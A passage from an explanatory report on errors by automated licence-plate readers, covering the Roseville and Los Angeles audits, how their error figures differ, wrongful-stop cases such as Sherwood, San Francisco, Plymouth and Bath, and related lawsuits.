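Photographing only the backs of cars is a weaker excuse. Plate readers have to do this in about 20 American states, where cars need only a rear plate. California cars have two plates, and photographing both would give the software a second chance when one is hard to read, but the lack of a front photo doesn't explain why it misread the rear plate. Jalopnik also points out that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment. If the cameras were old or badly placed, Flock could have replaced or moved them.

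The explanation limits how far the 71% figure generalises. The figure describes one city's cameras in 2023 and 2024, and a newer Flock camera close to the road may do much better. Only Flock knows how many other customers have older cameras on high poles.

Flock says that Roseville's cameras have improved significantly since then, but the police disputed this, according to a Business Insider report quoted by Techdirt. Davis Vanguard reports that the department considers its 2025 and 2026 data too incomplete to tell whether they have improved. In April 2025 the supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong, and that some errors involved characters that looked nothing alike.

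The bad week could have happened without the cameras getting worse. If 71% of alerts were still misreads and the errors were independent, about one in 44 weeks with 17 alerts would have at least 16 misreads. A supervisor is also more likely to write to the manufacturer after an unusually bad week. But if the misread rate had already fallen to 50%, such a week would occur only about once in 7,000. Repeated misreads of the same car would make such a week more likely, but it would still be hard to reconcile with a large improvement by April 2025. Flock could have fixed the problem after that.

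Roseville has kept the cameras. It has spent about $450,000 on Flock products since 2020 and meets with the company twice a month to discuss problems. Its police credit the system with solving crimes that might otherwise have remained unsolved. Those successes could come mostly from searches, which the department describes as the most common use.

### The Los Angeles audit

*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examines the police department's contracts and data sharing with three suppliers. However, its figures on what happened after an alert come from only one of them and cover alerts from 1 August to 30 September 2025.

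| Supplier | Cameras available to the department | In the outcome figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Axon Enterprise | About 1,500 inside patrol cars | Yes |
| Motorola Solutions | 140 on car roofs, 160 on poles, 7 on trailers | No |
| Flock Safety | 138 on poles | No |

Axon's application lets officers record what they did about an alert from an Axon camera. Motorola's application for the roof cameras keeps no such record, so the inspector general used an extract of 50,183 Axon alerts. These concerned only 5,911 different plates, because several patrol cars at one scene may photograph the same vehicle.

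| Recorded outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers confirmed the plate but took no action or selected no outcome | 4,575 |
| Officers confirmed the plate but recorded an action that didn't match events | 1,182 |
| Officers confirmed the plate, but the vehicle was not stolen | 161 |
| Police recovered a stolen vehicle | 337 |
| Police recovered a stolen plate from another vehicle | 24 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 |

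These numbers add up to 6,347, more than the 5,911 plates, so they can't be separate shares of one total. This is partly because the application allows officers to choose only one outcome, enters "no action taken" if they choose nothing, and lets several officers record different outcomes for the same incident. The inspector general warned that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

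The audit gives no number for misreads, so it doesn't show how many false alerts came from camera errors and how many from list errors. Officers can mark an alert as incorrect, and the inspector general notes that cameras misread letters, numbers and states, but the groups in the table don't show how many alerts officers rejected. The first three groups, all made up of plates that officers confirmed, total 5,918, which is more than the 5,911 plates, so some plates must appear more than once.

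All 161 false alerts in the findings therefore began with a correctly read plate. The inspector general lists delays in updating records as one possible cause, but doesn't give the cause of each alert. In 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, the police department says the errors generally come from delays outside its control, such as when another police force or the car's owner doesn't clear an entry.

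A breakdown by the origin of each entry would test that reply. The cameras check plates against three lists. Entries in the state's database stay until the agency that made them removes them, which a Los Angeles police unit does around the clock for the city's own cases. The county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically either. The police department's manual entries expire after three days, so they are less likely to be badly out of date. If many of the 161 cars matched the city's own entries in the state database, the department could have prevented those errors itself.

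### How 161 false alerts became an error rate of 32.3%

The 32.3% doesn't appear in the inspector general's findings. Slashdot quotes the article in which the technology site Futurism worked it out from the 161 false alerts and the 337 that led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle:

161 ÷ (161 + 337) = 32.3%.

The 32.3% figure leaves out most of the alerts, because nobody recorded whether the 4,575 vehicles in the largest group were still wanted. The share of false alerts among these three groups would be 3% (161 of 5,073) if all of those vehicles were still wanted, and 93% if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but the audit lacks the data to estimate where between them the true share falls. Officers could select only one outcome per stop, so some stolen cars recovered during an arrest may be counted as arrests instead of recoveries. Adding the 68 arrest stops to the denominator lowers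 the 32.3% to 28%.

The alerts behind the 32.3% figure came from Axon's cameras in patrol cars. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributes the figure to cameras supplied by Flock, possibly because Flock's application can search Axon's plate data.

The inspector general counted 161 alerts for which an investigation found that the vehicle wasn't stolen. 404 Media and Futurism also describe these as 161 innocent people pulled over. Some of the investigations probably involved a stop, but an officer could have cleared a parked car, or checked the records and driven on. Officers used high-risk tactics, which normally include drawn weapons, in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests. The inspector general doesn't give that figure for the 161 alerts, so the number of innocent drivers who faced a drawn gun is unknown.

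### Why the Flock agreement lapsed

The audit is dated 10 July 2026, the day before the department's agreement with Flock ended. The timing encouraged reports that the false alerts had ended the agreement, and 404 Media gave them as part of the reason. But the department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, spoke of data ownership and use in the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD suspends use of Flock surveillance cameras over privacy issues* (2026). According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements*, the department also wanted to be able to impose civil penalties if Flock shared data improperly.

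The inspector general found contradictory terms in the agreements with Flock. A 2023 agreement let Flock keep any recordings or data and use them for any purpose. A second, signed in 2025 for 50 cameras in an area damaged by wildfire, made the police the sole owner of the data but allowed Flock to anonymise and analyse it. No written agreement covered Flock's access to the plate data from Axon's cameras.

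Flock called the decision a surprise and blamed "misconceptions". KESQ reported in *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026) that on 14 July the Police Commission approved the inspector general's recommendation to suspend new plate readers and new contracts, whatever the supplier, until the city had consulted the public and reassessed its suppliers. By then the department was renegotiating with Flock, according to Rogelberg (2026). On 20 July, Los Angeles Council District 13 told residents in *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026) that the police weren't leaving the company after all.

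### Why 71%, 32.3% and 93% can't be compared

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | Alerts based on a misread plate | 1,427 alerts | Flock, Roseville, 2023–24 |
| 32.3% | Correctly read plates on cars that weren't stolen | 498 alerts, made up of these and recoveries | Axon, Los Angeles, August–September 2025 |
| 93% | Plates captured accurately | All plates that pass | Flock's claim about its own system |

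The two cities counted different kinds of error. Roseville's method would count all 161 false alerts in Los Angeles as correct matches, because the software had read the plates properly. The method behind the 32.3% would exclude Roseville's 1,011 misreads before calculating a rate, leaving only the 416 correct matches. Nobody has published a misread rate for the Los Angeles alerts, so these figures don't show that Axon's cameras are twice as reliable as Flock's.

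Both kinds of error can affect the same city. As a hypothetical example, if 32.3% of Roseville's 416 correct matches had been for cars that were no longer wanted, only about 282 of its 1,427 alerts would have been good. Alert precision would have been about 20% instead of 29%.

Both audits are also consistent with the claim of 93%, because wanted cars are so rare that even a small share of misreads can produce more alerts than the wanted cars do. Estimating read accuracy from Roseville's 1,011 misreads would require the number of reads over the two years and the chance that a misread matches the hot list. The department did not publish either figure with its review.

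### Do officers question fewer than one alert in a million?

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has claimed that officers question fewer than one alert in a million, according to Slashdot. The company's website gives a higher rate of nine per million, but that is for alerts "flagged as inaccurate", which may not mean the same as "questioned".

If rejecting an alert counts as questioning it, Roseville's figures seem inconsistent with the claim. Flock advertises 20 billion reads a month. If 0.2% of them match a hot list, as in the Maryland finding, the national total is 40 million alerts a month, and one in a million of those is 40. Roseville's dispatchers alone rejected about 42 a month. Flock's network was also smaller in 2023 and 2024 than it is now, so the claimed rate would have implied fewer than 40 questioned alerts a month nationally.

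Oakland's Flock cameras produced 1,099,837 hot-list alerts in 2025, according to a police report cited in TopGir's *Oakland Police Turned Off Stolen Car Alerts Due to Their Overwhelming Volume*. At Langley's rate, officers would have questioned about one of them.

Langley may be counting only complaints that reach Flock through a formal channel. Roseville complained dozens of times, but one of those messages covered 16 wrong alerts. Slashdot also mentions a Sacramento officer who received several false alerts about one vehicle because of misread characters. Officers outside Roseville may not report misreads at all. A low complaint rate is therefore compatible with a high error rate, and Langley's claim is not evidence of accuracy unless Flock can show that officers report most of the errors they find.

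Langley considers the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the national database of wanted people and stolen property, to be "the biggest issue". He has complained about its archaic structure and described a "suppression" feature that Flock uses to work around it. The Los Angeles audit partly supports his view, since outdated entries do cause false alerts there, although the lists in that audit belong to the state, the county and the city rather than the FBI. Roseville's 1,011 misreads are software errors, such as reading that driver's 9 as an 8, and would occur even with a perfect database.

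Suppressing alerts for a plate that the system often misreads would spare its owner trouble, but police might then miss the car if it were later stolen, a risk Jalopnik raised. It would be safer to suppress only alerts that match his plate to the entry it resembles, and leave his real number searchable.

### What agencies check and publish

Police departments audit their plate readers mostly to find out who has used them. Roseville's professional standards unit reviews user accounts, searches and manual hot-list entries every 60 days. In Los Angeles, a technology unit inspects officers' search terms each month without formally documenting the results, and the department's audit division has issued one report, in 2022. These checks can reveal misuse by officers but would not reveal recurring camera errors, such as reading 9 as 8.

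California's law on plate readers, Senate Bill 34 of 2015, requires police to publish a usage and privacy policy and to protect the data, but according to the inspector general it doesn't create a comprehensive system of transparency or oversight. The California State Auditor reviewed four agencies in 2020. CBS News reported that Los Angeles police then held more than 320 million plate images, of which 400,000, or one in 800, had matched a list. These figures don't show how many of the matches were correct. The auditor recommended data safeguards in the city's contracts, and six years later the inspector general was still asking for them.

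Seattle's law goes further by requiring the city's inspector general to review police surveillance technology every year. Despite this annual requirement, the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2023) covers plate readers in patrol cars for both 2021 and 2022 in a single report. The review's purpose is to assess whether police complied with the surveillance law, not whether the cameras were accurate.

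Many American agencies also run a transparency portal, a public web page that typically shows the past month's reads, hot-list hits and searches. These figures show how heavily police use the system, but hits are counted before anyone has checked them, so dividing hits by reads gives the alert rate, not the error rate. Roseville's page is unusually informative because it separates correct matches from misreads, though it omits the total number of reads and the method.

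British police standards treat capture and reading as separate tasks. The usually quoted minimum for a fixed camera is to capture 98% of the plates a person could read and to read 95% of those correctly, or about 93% overall. If exactly 95% of reads were correct, the 90 million that police cameras send to the national system each day would include 4.5 million misreads. Testers can check a camera against such a standard before police rely on it, which is an advantage over a manufacturer's claim about optimal conditions. However, a camera could meet the standard and still produce mostly false alerts on a road where wanted cars are rare. A standard for alerts would also have to set a minimum precision, and police would have to measure it on the lists they use.

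### What an error report should contain

The Los Angeles inspector general recommended a standard way to document traffic stops that begin with an alert. This would record the outcomes of those stops, but separating camera errors from list errors requires recording every alert, including those that never lead to a stop.

| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Camera, supplier, software version, date and time | Shows whether errors come from one badly placed camera or an old version, and prevents confusion between Axon and Flock |
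| Text and state as read, with the confidence score | Shows which characters and designs the software confuses |
| Text and state as a person reads them from the photograph | Separates misreads, jurisdiction errors and false plate detections |
| Hot-list entry, the agency that made it, and the dates of entry and last check | Identifies partial matches and outdated entries, and who should have removed them |
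| Number of earlier alerts for the same car | Separates many affected drivers from one driver with many alerts |
| Who found the error, and whether before or after a stop | Shows which safeguard worked |
| Every action that officers took, including drawn weapons | Avoids the single-choice record that distorted the Los Angeles data |

A plate number with a time and place is personal information, so the public version should contain totals instead of individual records. Auditors would need the photographs, though, and under Roseville's 60-day limit these would be deleted long before an annual review. A reasonable exception would be to keep only the images from disputed alerts for longer. Each published total should come with the number of reads and alerts from the same cameras over the same period.

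Not every department could complete this form for every alert. Roseville's dispatchers received about two alerts a day. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports that more than 620,000 of Oakland's 2025 alerts concerned stolen vehicles or plates, and that officers left some of these alerts switched off because they couldn't keep up. The 620,000 alerts average about 1,700 a day, and checking that many at two minutes each would take nearly 57 hours. One stolen car can set off many alerts, so grouping them by plate would reduce the work.

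A random sample of about 400 alerts would be enough to measure the error rate with a margin of error of five percentage points or less, whether the city produces ten thousand alerts a year or a million. In Los Angeles, a sample of that size from the 4,575 alerts with no recorded action could have replaced the range of 3% to 93% with a usable estimate, if investigators had checked whether each vehicle was still wanted while the records were fresh. Police would need a separate test for missed cars, such as driving cars with known plates past the cameras.

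## Wrongful stops and mistaken fines: case reports and lawsuits

The Roseville and Los Angeles audits tracked what happened after alerts, while case reports start with a wrongful stop or fine and trace it back to the mistake. These reports show in detail how one wrong character can lead to someone being handcuffed, but not how often this happens, because most cases become known only when the person affected talks to a journalist or a lawyer.

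### Who collects the cases

The Institute for Justice's list of American cases, compiled from media reports and court records, has grown from 27 to 37 entries. One entry is Roseville's audit total rather than a single case. Of the other 36 entries, 28 involve Flock cameras, three name a different maker and five name none. The list covers only fixed plate readers and excludes patrol-car, traffic and toll cameras. Some entries aren't traffic stops. In Richmond, Virginia, police towed a car, and in Lexington, Kentucky, they came to a couple's home at night with guns drawn.

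The Institute for Justice's wider collection, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), lists 197 incidents. Most involve officers who misused the system, for example to follow a former partner, so the total is a poor measure of camera errors.

CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* reports more than a dozen wrongful stops that its journalists verified in a six-month investigation. They found that machine and human errors often combined.

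The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving artificial intelligence, lists at least three wrongful stops. *Incident 246* concerns a 2014 stop in a Kansas City suburb, where a plate reader misread a 7 as a 2 and police stopped a BMW while looking for a stolen Oldsmobile. The database groups later incidents with the same causes, harms and system under the first one as "variants", so a hundred identical errors could appear as one entry.

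None of these collections can give an error rate, because none records how many alerts or stops were correct. The Institute for Justice's list can also miss many errors. It has no entry from Illinois, although the institute's own article describes errors in Oak Park, Illinois, the only place it found that regularly publishes them. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. Oak Park ended its Flock contract in August 2025.

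The worst cases are also more likely to get publicity. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds of the cases the institute analysed, but the share among all wrongful stops is probably lower, because a driver who gets an apology after five minutes has little reason to call a newspaper. Of the 36 cases, 11 date from the first nine months of 2026, compared with six from the whole of 2025. The increase could be due to more errors, more cameras or more journalists looking for such stories.

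The recorded causes aren't always reliable either. The institute lists a 2020 stop in Aurora, Colorado, as a misread. According to CBS News, police had matched a family's Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. If both plates had the same characters, the error was over which state issued the plate, and more accurate character recognition would not have prevented it.

Four well-documented cases show different ways an error can reach a driver. Flock supplied the cameras in Sherwood and Plymouth. The San Francisco stop happened eight years before Flock existed, and the camera in Bath enforced a British bus lane.

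| Case | What the camera saw | What the system returned | What would have exposed the error | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood, Arkansas, 2026 | APX55X on a black Chevrolet Tahoe | APX55Y, a stolen plate | Reading the plate on the car and giving it to a dispatcher | Police handcuffed two adults at gunpoint, then released them |
| San Francisco, 2009 | 5SOW350 on a burgundy Lexus | 5SOW750, the plate of a grey truck | Reading all seven characters on the car | Police handcuffed the driver at gunpoint; the city later paid $495,000 |
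| Plymouth, Minnesota, 2026 | 34 10 DTM on a gold Range Rover | 34 DTM, an incomplete entry for a lost plate | Comparing the photograph with the entry | Four police cars boxed in a couple |
| Bath, England, 2021 | KNITTER on a pedestrian's T-shirt | KN19 TER, a Volkswagen's plate | Looking for a vehicle in the picture | The council issued a fine, then cancelled it |

### Sherwood: the officer and the camera both read a Y

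On 11 February 2026, police in Sherwood received an alert for a stolen plate, APX55Y. Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate* (2026) reports that an officer stopped a Tahoe, ordered the driver out at gunpoint and handcuffed them. A second officer did the same to the driver's partner. Their six-week-old baby was in the back, according to the Institute for Justice. A dispatcher then radioed that the plate was not in the national database. The first officer soon realised that the car's plate ended in X rather than Y, and the officers released the couple.

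In his incident report, quoted in Carscoops' *Arkansas Police Drew Guns On A Family*, the officer wrote that he had "confirmed" the camera's picture before the stop and had seen APX55Y himself. He blamed the misreading on a broken border around the plate.

The border may have hidden one of the lower strokes of the X, making it look like a Y in the photograph. Or the photograph may have shown an X, and the officer misread it as a Y because the alert had led him to expect one. Carscoops thinks the officer made a mistake, but only the photograph could show which explanation is right.

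Either way, looking at the alert's picture was a weak check, because if something hides part of a character, the software and the officer are both reading the same obscured image. It would have been better to read the plate from the car and ask the dispatcher about that number before drawing a gun. The dispatcher answered when both adults were already in handcuffs.

The error was also harder to notice because the alert was for a stolen plate, not a stolen car with a known make and colour. A thief can put a stolen plate on any vehicle, so nothing about the Tahoe would have looked wrong.

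### San Francisco: an illegible photograph and a red light

Denise Green, a 47-year-old driver for San Francisco's transit system, was on her way home late on 30 March 2009 when she passed a patrol car with a plate reader. *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014), written by Judge Sessions for a federal appeal court, describes the chain of errors that followed.

The system read the 3 on her plate as a 7. The photograph was too dark and blurred to read, and the officer in the patrol car couldn't see the plate itself. He and his partner had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the number to the dispatcher and described a dark Lexus. The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted, but said it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

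A sergeant nearby heard all this, saw Green's car and noticed that its plate began with the same three characters as the wanted one. That was weak evidence, since as many as 26,000 Californian plates can begin with 5SO (26 possible letters followed by 1,000 three-digit numbers). While he waited for other officers, he followed her and stopped behind her at a red light, where he had a clear view of the plate but didn't read the rest of it.

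At least four officers then stopped Green and pointed guns, including a shotgun, at her. The sergeant made her kneel and handcuffed her, and officers searched her and the car. The sergeant checked her full plate number only afterwards, and found that the Lexus was hers and had never been reported stolen. Green said that she spent at least ten minutes in handcuffs and that the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. The police said it was much shorter.

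San Francisco trained officers to check, after an alert, that the car carried the number the camera had read and that the number was still wanted. The dispatcher checked that the number was still wanted, but nobody compared it with the car's plate. The sergeant admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the whole plate.

The trial judge nevertheless ruled for the city without a trial. He thought the sergeant had reasonably, though mistakenly, assumed that the officer in the patrol car had compared the plates. The appeal court reversed this decision in 2014. A judge may rule without a trial only if the other side would lose even if every disputed fact were decided in its favour, and the court found that a reasonable jury could side with Green on several points.

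One question was whether police had reasonable suspicion, which American law requires even for a brief stop. The city accepted that an unconfirmed alert wasn't enough. An officer can usually rely on a colleague's information, but this colleague had never said he had checked the plate, and no policy made the check his job alone. The sergeant also knew that the wanted plate belonged to a truck, not a car. The city argued that the mismatch suggested a second crime, putting stolen plates on another car. The court thought the mismatch arguably called for more checking, especially because the system often made mistakes.

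The court also considered whether the stop had become an arrest, which requires stronger evidence, called probable cause. It normally allows such forceful tactics in a brief stop only in special circumstances, such as when a suspect resists, may be armed or has just been linked to a violent crime. Green had cooperated throughout, and police had no information that she was armed. Suspicion of driving a stolen vehicle did not by itself show that she was dangerous. For similar reasons, a jury could find the force excessive. The court refused to give the sergeant qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violate a clearly established right.

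The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, read the ruling as notice to police that an alert without human verification doesn't justify a stop. That reading fits the court's reasoning, but the city had not disputed the principle. The court refused to rule for Green without a trial, and it didn't find that police had broken the law. Its decisions bind lower federal courts only in the western states, not in Arkansas or Minnesota.

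San Francisco later paid Green $495,000, according to Gowri Nayar's article for EFF. ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* reports that Green needed counselling and missed several weeks of work.

### Plymouth: two missing digits

The Plymouth stop began with a clerical error in California. A production company lost a New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot, and someone entered it in the national database as 34 DTM. The plate belonged to Jaguar Land Rover, which puts similar plates on cars it lends to journalists. Joel Feder, a journalist at the motoring site The Drive, was in Minnesota with one of those cars, which had the plate 34 10 DTM. The middle two digits on these plates are smaller than the rest.

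On 28 June 2026, a Plymouth officer received a Flock alert for 34DTM. According to the Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026), he looked up that number in the national database and learned that it was a lost manufacturer's plate. This check could not reveal the error because he searched for the incomplete number from the alert. Searching for 3410DTM, the full number on the car, would have been more useful.

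The officers found the Range Rover parked and empty outside a shop and waited for the driver to return. When Feder and his wife got in, four police cars boxed them in. Feder recalls in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that the officers had their hands on their guns and asked whether he was armed. One of them later showed him the alert on a phone. In the alert's photograph, the plate clearly read 34 10 DTM, with the words "VEHICLE MFR" along the bottom.

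A phone call to Jaguar Land Rover explained the mistake. The police record spans 80 minutes. Feder was told at the scene that police had been following the car through Flock cameras for days. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* says it was a week, but in CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen* (2026), the police chief dates the Californian report to 24 June, only four days before the stop.

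Flock's communications chief, Joshua Thomas, said the software had worked as intended. "It was asked, can you find this? And it did find that," he told The Drive. In remarks that Schneier reposted on his blog, Thomas added that the system would have sent the alert even if the 10 had been full size, because Flock sends alerts on partial matches by design.

It is unclear from his account what the software read. It may have missed the small digits and returned 34DTM, an exact match for the faulty entry. Or it may have read all seven characters and accepted the entry as a partial match, which would require a matching rule that ignores characters in the middle of a plate. Under such a rule, the entry fits 100 plates of this design if a gap is allowed only between the 34 and the DTM, and 523 if the 3 and the 4 can also be apart, as in 3104 DTM.

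The fix depends on which of these errors occurred. If the software read all seven characters, Flock could have labelled the alert "partial match" and highlighted the extra "10". Jalopnik argues that such a warning would probably have led to a calmer response, and Thomas agreed there was room for improvement. If the software missed the small digits, it would have had no basis for the warning, and only better recognition or a person looking at the picture could have exposed the error.

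Other drivers were at risk for as long as the entry stayed in the database. An officer told Feder that cameras around Minnesota were tracking four more cars with similar plates that week. Police in Nebraska later stopped another motoring journalist, Tim Esterdahl, in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. He had read about Feder's case and could explain the problem, but the officer kept him for about an hour. The officer couldn't use the car's identification number to resolve the matter, because Jaguar Land Rover had never sold the car and the police computer had no record of it.

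Plymouth police couldn't correct the entry because only the agency that made it could. The Plymouth report identifies that agency as the Los Angeles police, while Jalopnik identifies it as the county sheriff's department. In *Flock’s CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Feder that a police department can suppress an alert in Flock's system, but only for its own officers. Feder could therefore still have been stopped in Minneapolis.

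Langley proposed letting any agency challenge an entry in the national database. The entry would be removed unless the agency that made it objected within a day or a week. This could have prevented Esterdahl's stop. Langley also suggested that entries expire after 7 or 30 days unless police renew them, as entries on Flock's local lists do. That would help with recovered rental cars but wouldn't have helped Feder, because the faulty entry was only four days old. A warning that a New Jersey manufacturer's plate should have seven characters would have caught that mistake when someone typed it in.

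### Bath: a T-shirt gets a fine

In 2021 David Knight, who lived in Surrey, received a penalty for driving his Volkswagen in a bus lane in Bath, 120 miles from home. His personalised plate was KN19 TER. The picture sent with the penalty showed a woman walking in the bus lane in a top with the word KNITTER across the front, and no vehicle.

Autoblog (2021) places the camera at Pulteney Bridge, and Local Transport Today also covered the case in *Bus lane camera’s sweater PCN was not a stitch-up* (2021). The reports differ on details, including whether the woman wore a T-shirt or a sweater. The Independent's *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman’s top* gives the fine as £90, while its *Couple given driving ticket after CCTV mistakes woman's shirt for number plate* gives £60. Both figures are probably right, because The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks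 Pedestrian’s Shirt Is a License Plate* reports that the fine rose from $83 to $124, which matches £60 and £90 at the exchange rate of the time.

The software detected a plate where there was none and read it as a valid number, as with the invented BIG BOSS sticker in the first section. KNITTER has seven letters, and a system designed for the current British format, with digits in third and fourth position, would readily turn the I into a 1. The 9 is harder to explain, since a T looks more like a 7. The Drive reports that the strap of the woman's bag covered part of the word, which may have changed the letter's shape.

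The case also shows why such errors seldom become known. If the software had returned a number that didn't belong to any car, the council would have had nobody to fine and the error would not have made the news.

A clerk could have caught the mistake by looking for a vehicle in the picture. Some councils require this kind of review, including the City of Wolverhampton Council, where authorised staff assess the footage of each suspected bus lane offence. It is unclear from the reports from Bath whether someone there missed the error or nobody checked the picture. When the couple complained, council staff "burst out laughing" and cancelled the fine.

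The harm to Knight was small partly because the penalty process gave him the photograph along with the accusation and let him dispute it from home. Feder saw his photograph only after police had boxed him in.

### Correct plates, wrong suspicions

Comparing a photograph with a hot list can expose a misread, but some innocent drivers' plates really are on the list. In 2018 police near Hercules, California, held Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint after a Vigilant Solutions camera flagged their rental car. The New York Times' *When License-Plate Surveillance Goes Horribly Wrong* (2019) reports that the car had been stolen earlier in 2018 and recovered, but the list had not been updated. Police released the brothers after about 40 minutes.

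The same article cites a regional intelligence centre's estimate that plate readers have a 10% error rate. Most misreads match nothing on a hot list, so the estimate doesn't support Hofer's worry about one in ten innocent people facing a gun. His own car's plate was read correctly.

A more recent case involved a Flock camera in Brookfield, Wisconsin. In August 2026, police stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint twice in one week because of an alert linking her car to a homicide. According to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*, Milwaukee police admitted that an employee should have deleted the alert days earlier. The Institute for Justice also lists three Colorado drivers whom police repeatedly stopped after officers mistakenly put their plates on a Flock hot list.

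The longest detentions on the institute's list came from police linking the wrong car or driver to a crime, rather than from misread characters.

| Place and date | Police suspicion | Time in jail |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, October 2024 | Road-rage shooting | 30 days |
| San Diego, November 2025 | Attempted carjacking | Nearly a month |
| Volusia County, Florida, April 2026 | Fatal accident | 13 days |
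| Port Canaveral, Florida, April 2024 | Earlier police chase | 12 days |

*The four entries on the Institute for Justice's list with more than a day in jail. All involved Flock cameras.*

San Diego police had no plate number and searched for a red Alfa Romeo. Flock's system found one, but it had been five miles away at the time of the crime. The error was matching the wrong car, rather than misreading a plate.

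Detroit police made a similar mistake while looking for a Dodge Charger after a shooting. They used plate readers to list Chargers in the area, including one that had been two miles away. Nayar writes that officers handcuffed its owner, put her two-year-old son in a police car and kept her vehicle for three weeks. The car in the shooting had a missing fog light, but nobody checked whether hers did.

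### Who should catch the error?

Flock regards an alert as something for police to investigate, and after the Plymouth stop it told CBS News that police should not base a stop on an alert alone. Thomas mostly blamed the people who entered an incomplete number and then failed to notice the difference. Both points are true of Plymouth, but Flock chose to send alerts on partial matches and, by its own account, knew that officers would have to catch the false ones.

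Langley told Feder that the company also filters alerts before officers see them. If the software is 99% confident of four characters but only 80% confident of the fifth, it saves the image and sends no alert. He said the company does this because even trained officers will make mistakes. He didn't disclose the threshold, so outsiders can't judge how strict the filter is.

A filter of this kind removes uncertain reads but does not catch confident mistakes. If a plate border makes an X look like a Y, the software may give the Y a high score. Roseville's 1,011 misreads date from 2023 and 2024 and may have occurred before Flock adopted its present settings, but the Sherwood alert came in 2026. The filter also does not catch errors in the list itself.

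Critics reply that police often treat the alert as proof. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, argues that an unconfirmed computer match falls far short of the suspicion needed to hold someone at gunpoint. Nayar writes that too many officers react recklessly to alerts, and that this can worsen discrimination in policing. The drivers in Aurora and San Francisco were both Black, but two cases are too few to tell whether plate-reader stops affect Black drivers more often.

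Part of the danger comes from police tactics rather than the camera. Many departments treat a suspected stolen car as a high-risk stop, in which several officers draw their weapons before they know who is inside. An alert can trigger such a stop before anyone has looked for signs of danger. Practice varies between departments, and a Plymouth officer told Feder that police in neighbouring Minneapolis would have come with guns drawn.

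The case lists can't show how often verification works, because a successful check leaves no wrongful stop to report. The best evidence that it works comes from Roseville, where dispatchers compared the plate with the entry before a stop and none of the 1,011 misreads led to one. This is the police department's account of its own work, but it suggests that a routine visual check can keep nearly all misreads from leading to stops.

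Oak Park's results are less encouraging, with at least a third of stops ending in a release because of data problems. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because comparing plates doesn't reveal an outdated entry. Hofer told CBS News that manual checks are necessary but can't catch every faulty entry.

The causes listed by the Institute for Justice also fit this explanation. The institute attributes about a third of its cases to machine errors, whereas misreads made up 71% of Roseville's alerts. If officers everywhere ignored the photographs, misreads would probably account for more of the wrongful stops. The comparison is rough because the institute's list also includes failed investigations and covers many cities.

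A rule that requires both checks would need to specify who makes them. In San Francisco, the officer in the patrol car and the sergeant each left the visual check to the other. The model policy of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which the appeal court quoted, requires officers to compare the plates before a stop, but to confirm that the vehicle is still wanted only "when circumstances allow". That exception makes sense if a suspect is driving away, but not if the car is parked and empty, as it was in Plymouth.

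### Settlements and recent rulings

Most lawsuits by drivers have been against the police and the cities that employ them. Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million over its 2020 stop, in which officers made a mother and her family, including a six-year-old girl, lie face down on hot pavement. San Francisco paid Green about a quarter of that, and Hofer received $49,500. These sums reflect how officers treated people as well as the original error, so they can't be used to estimate the payout for a misread alone.

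Lawsuits over wrongful stops give cities a reason to require better checks. They put less pressure on manufacturers, which weren't defendants in Green's case. A city could change this through its contract, for example by making the supplier pay part of any settlement that follows a misread. It would also have to keep the photograph and the alert so that the city and the supplier could determine whether the camera or the officer made the mistake.

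More recent court decisions have instead considered whether police need a warrant to record the movements of everyone who drives past. A court upheld Norfolk's network of Flock cameras, and the residents who had sued announced an appeal in January 2026. A court dismissed a similar case against the Illinois State Police but allowed the residents who brought it to sue again. Even a final victory for the police in these cases wouldn't settle when an officer may stop a driver based on an unchecked alert.

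## Trials of cameras that detect weapons, behaviour and other objects

Software that looks for objects such as abandoned suitcases and drawn guns uses the same kind of detector as a plate reader. Trials in France and London, and a false gun alert at an American school, show that it also makes the same kinds of mistake. Flock supplied none of these systems. A police officer who doubts a plate reader can compare the photograph with the hot list, but someone who receives an alert about a suitcase or a gun can check only the picture.

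### France's Olympic trial

A French law of 19 May 2023 allowed police and transport operators to run detection software on live surveillance video until 31 March 2025. They could use it only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The software could report a situation, such as a person in a closed area, but could not identify anyone. The law also set up an evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation), whose report *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025) gives figures for each operator.

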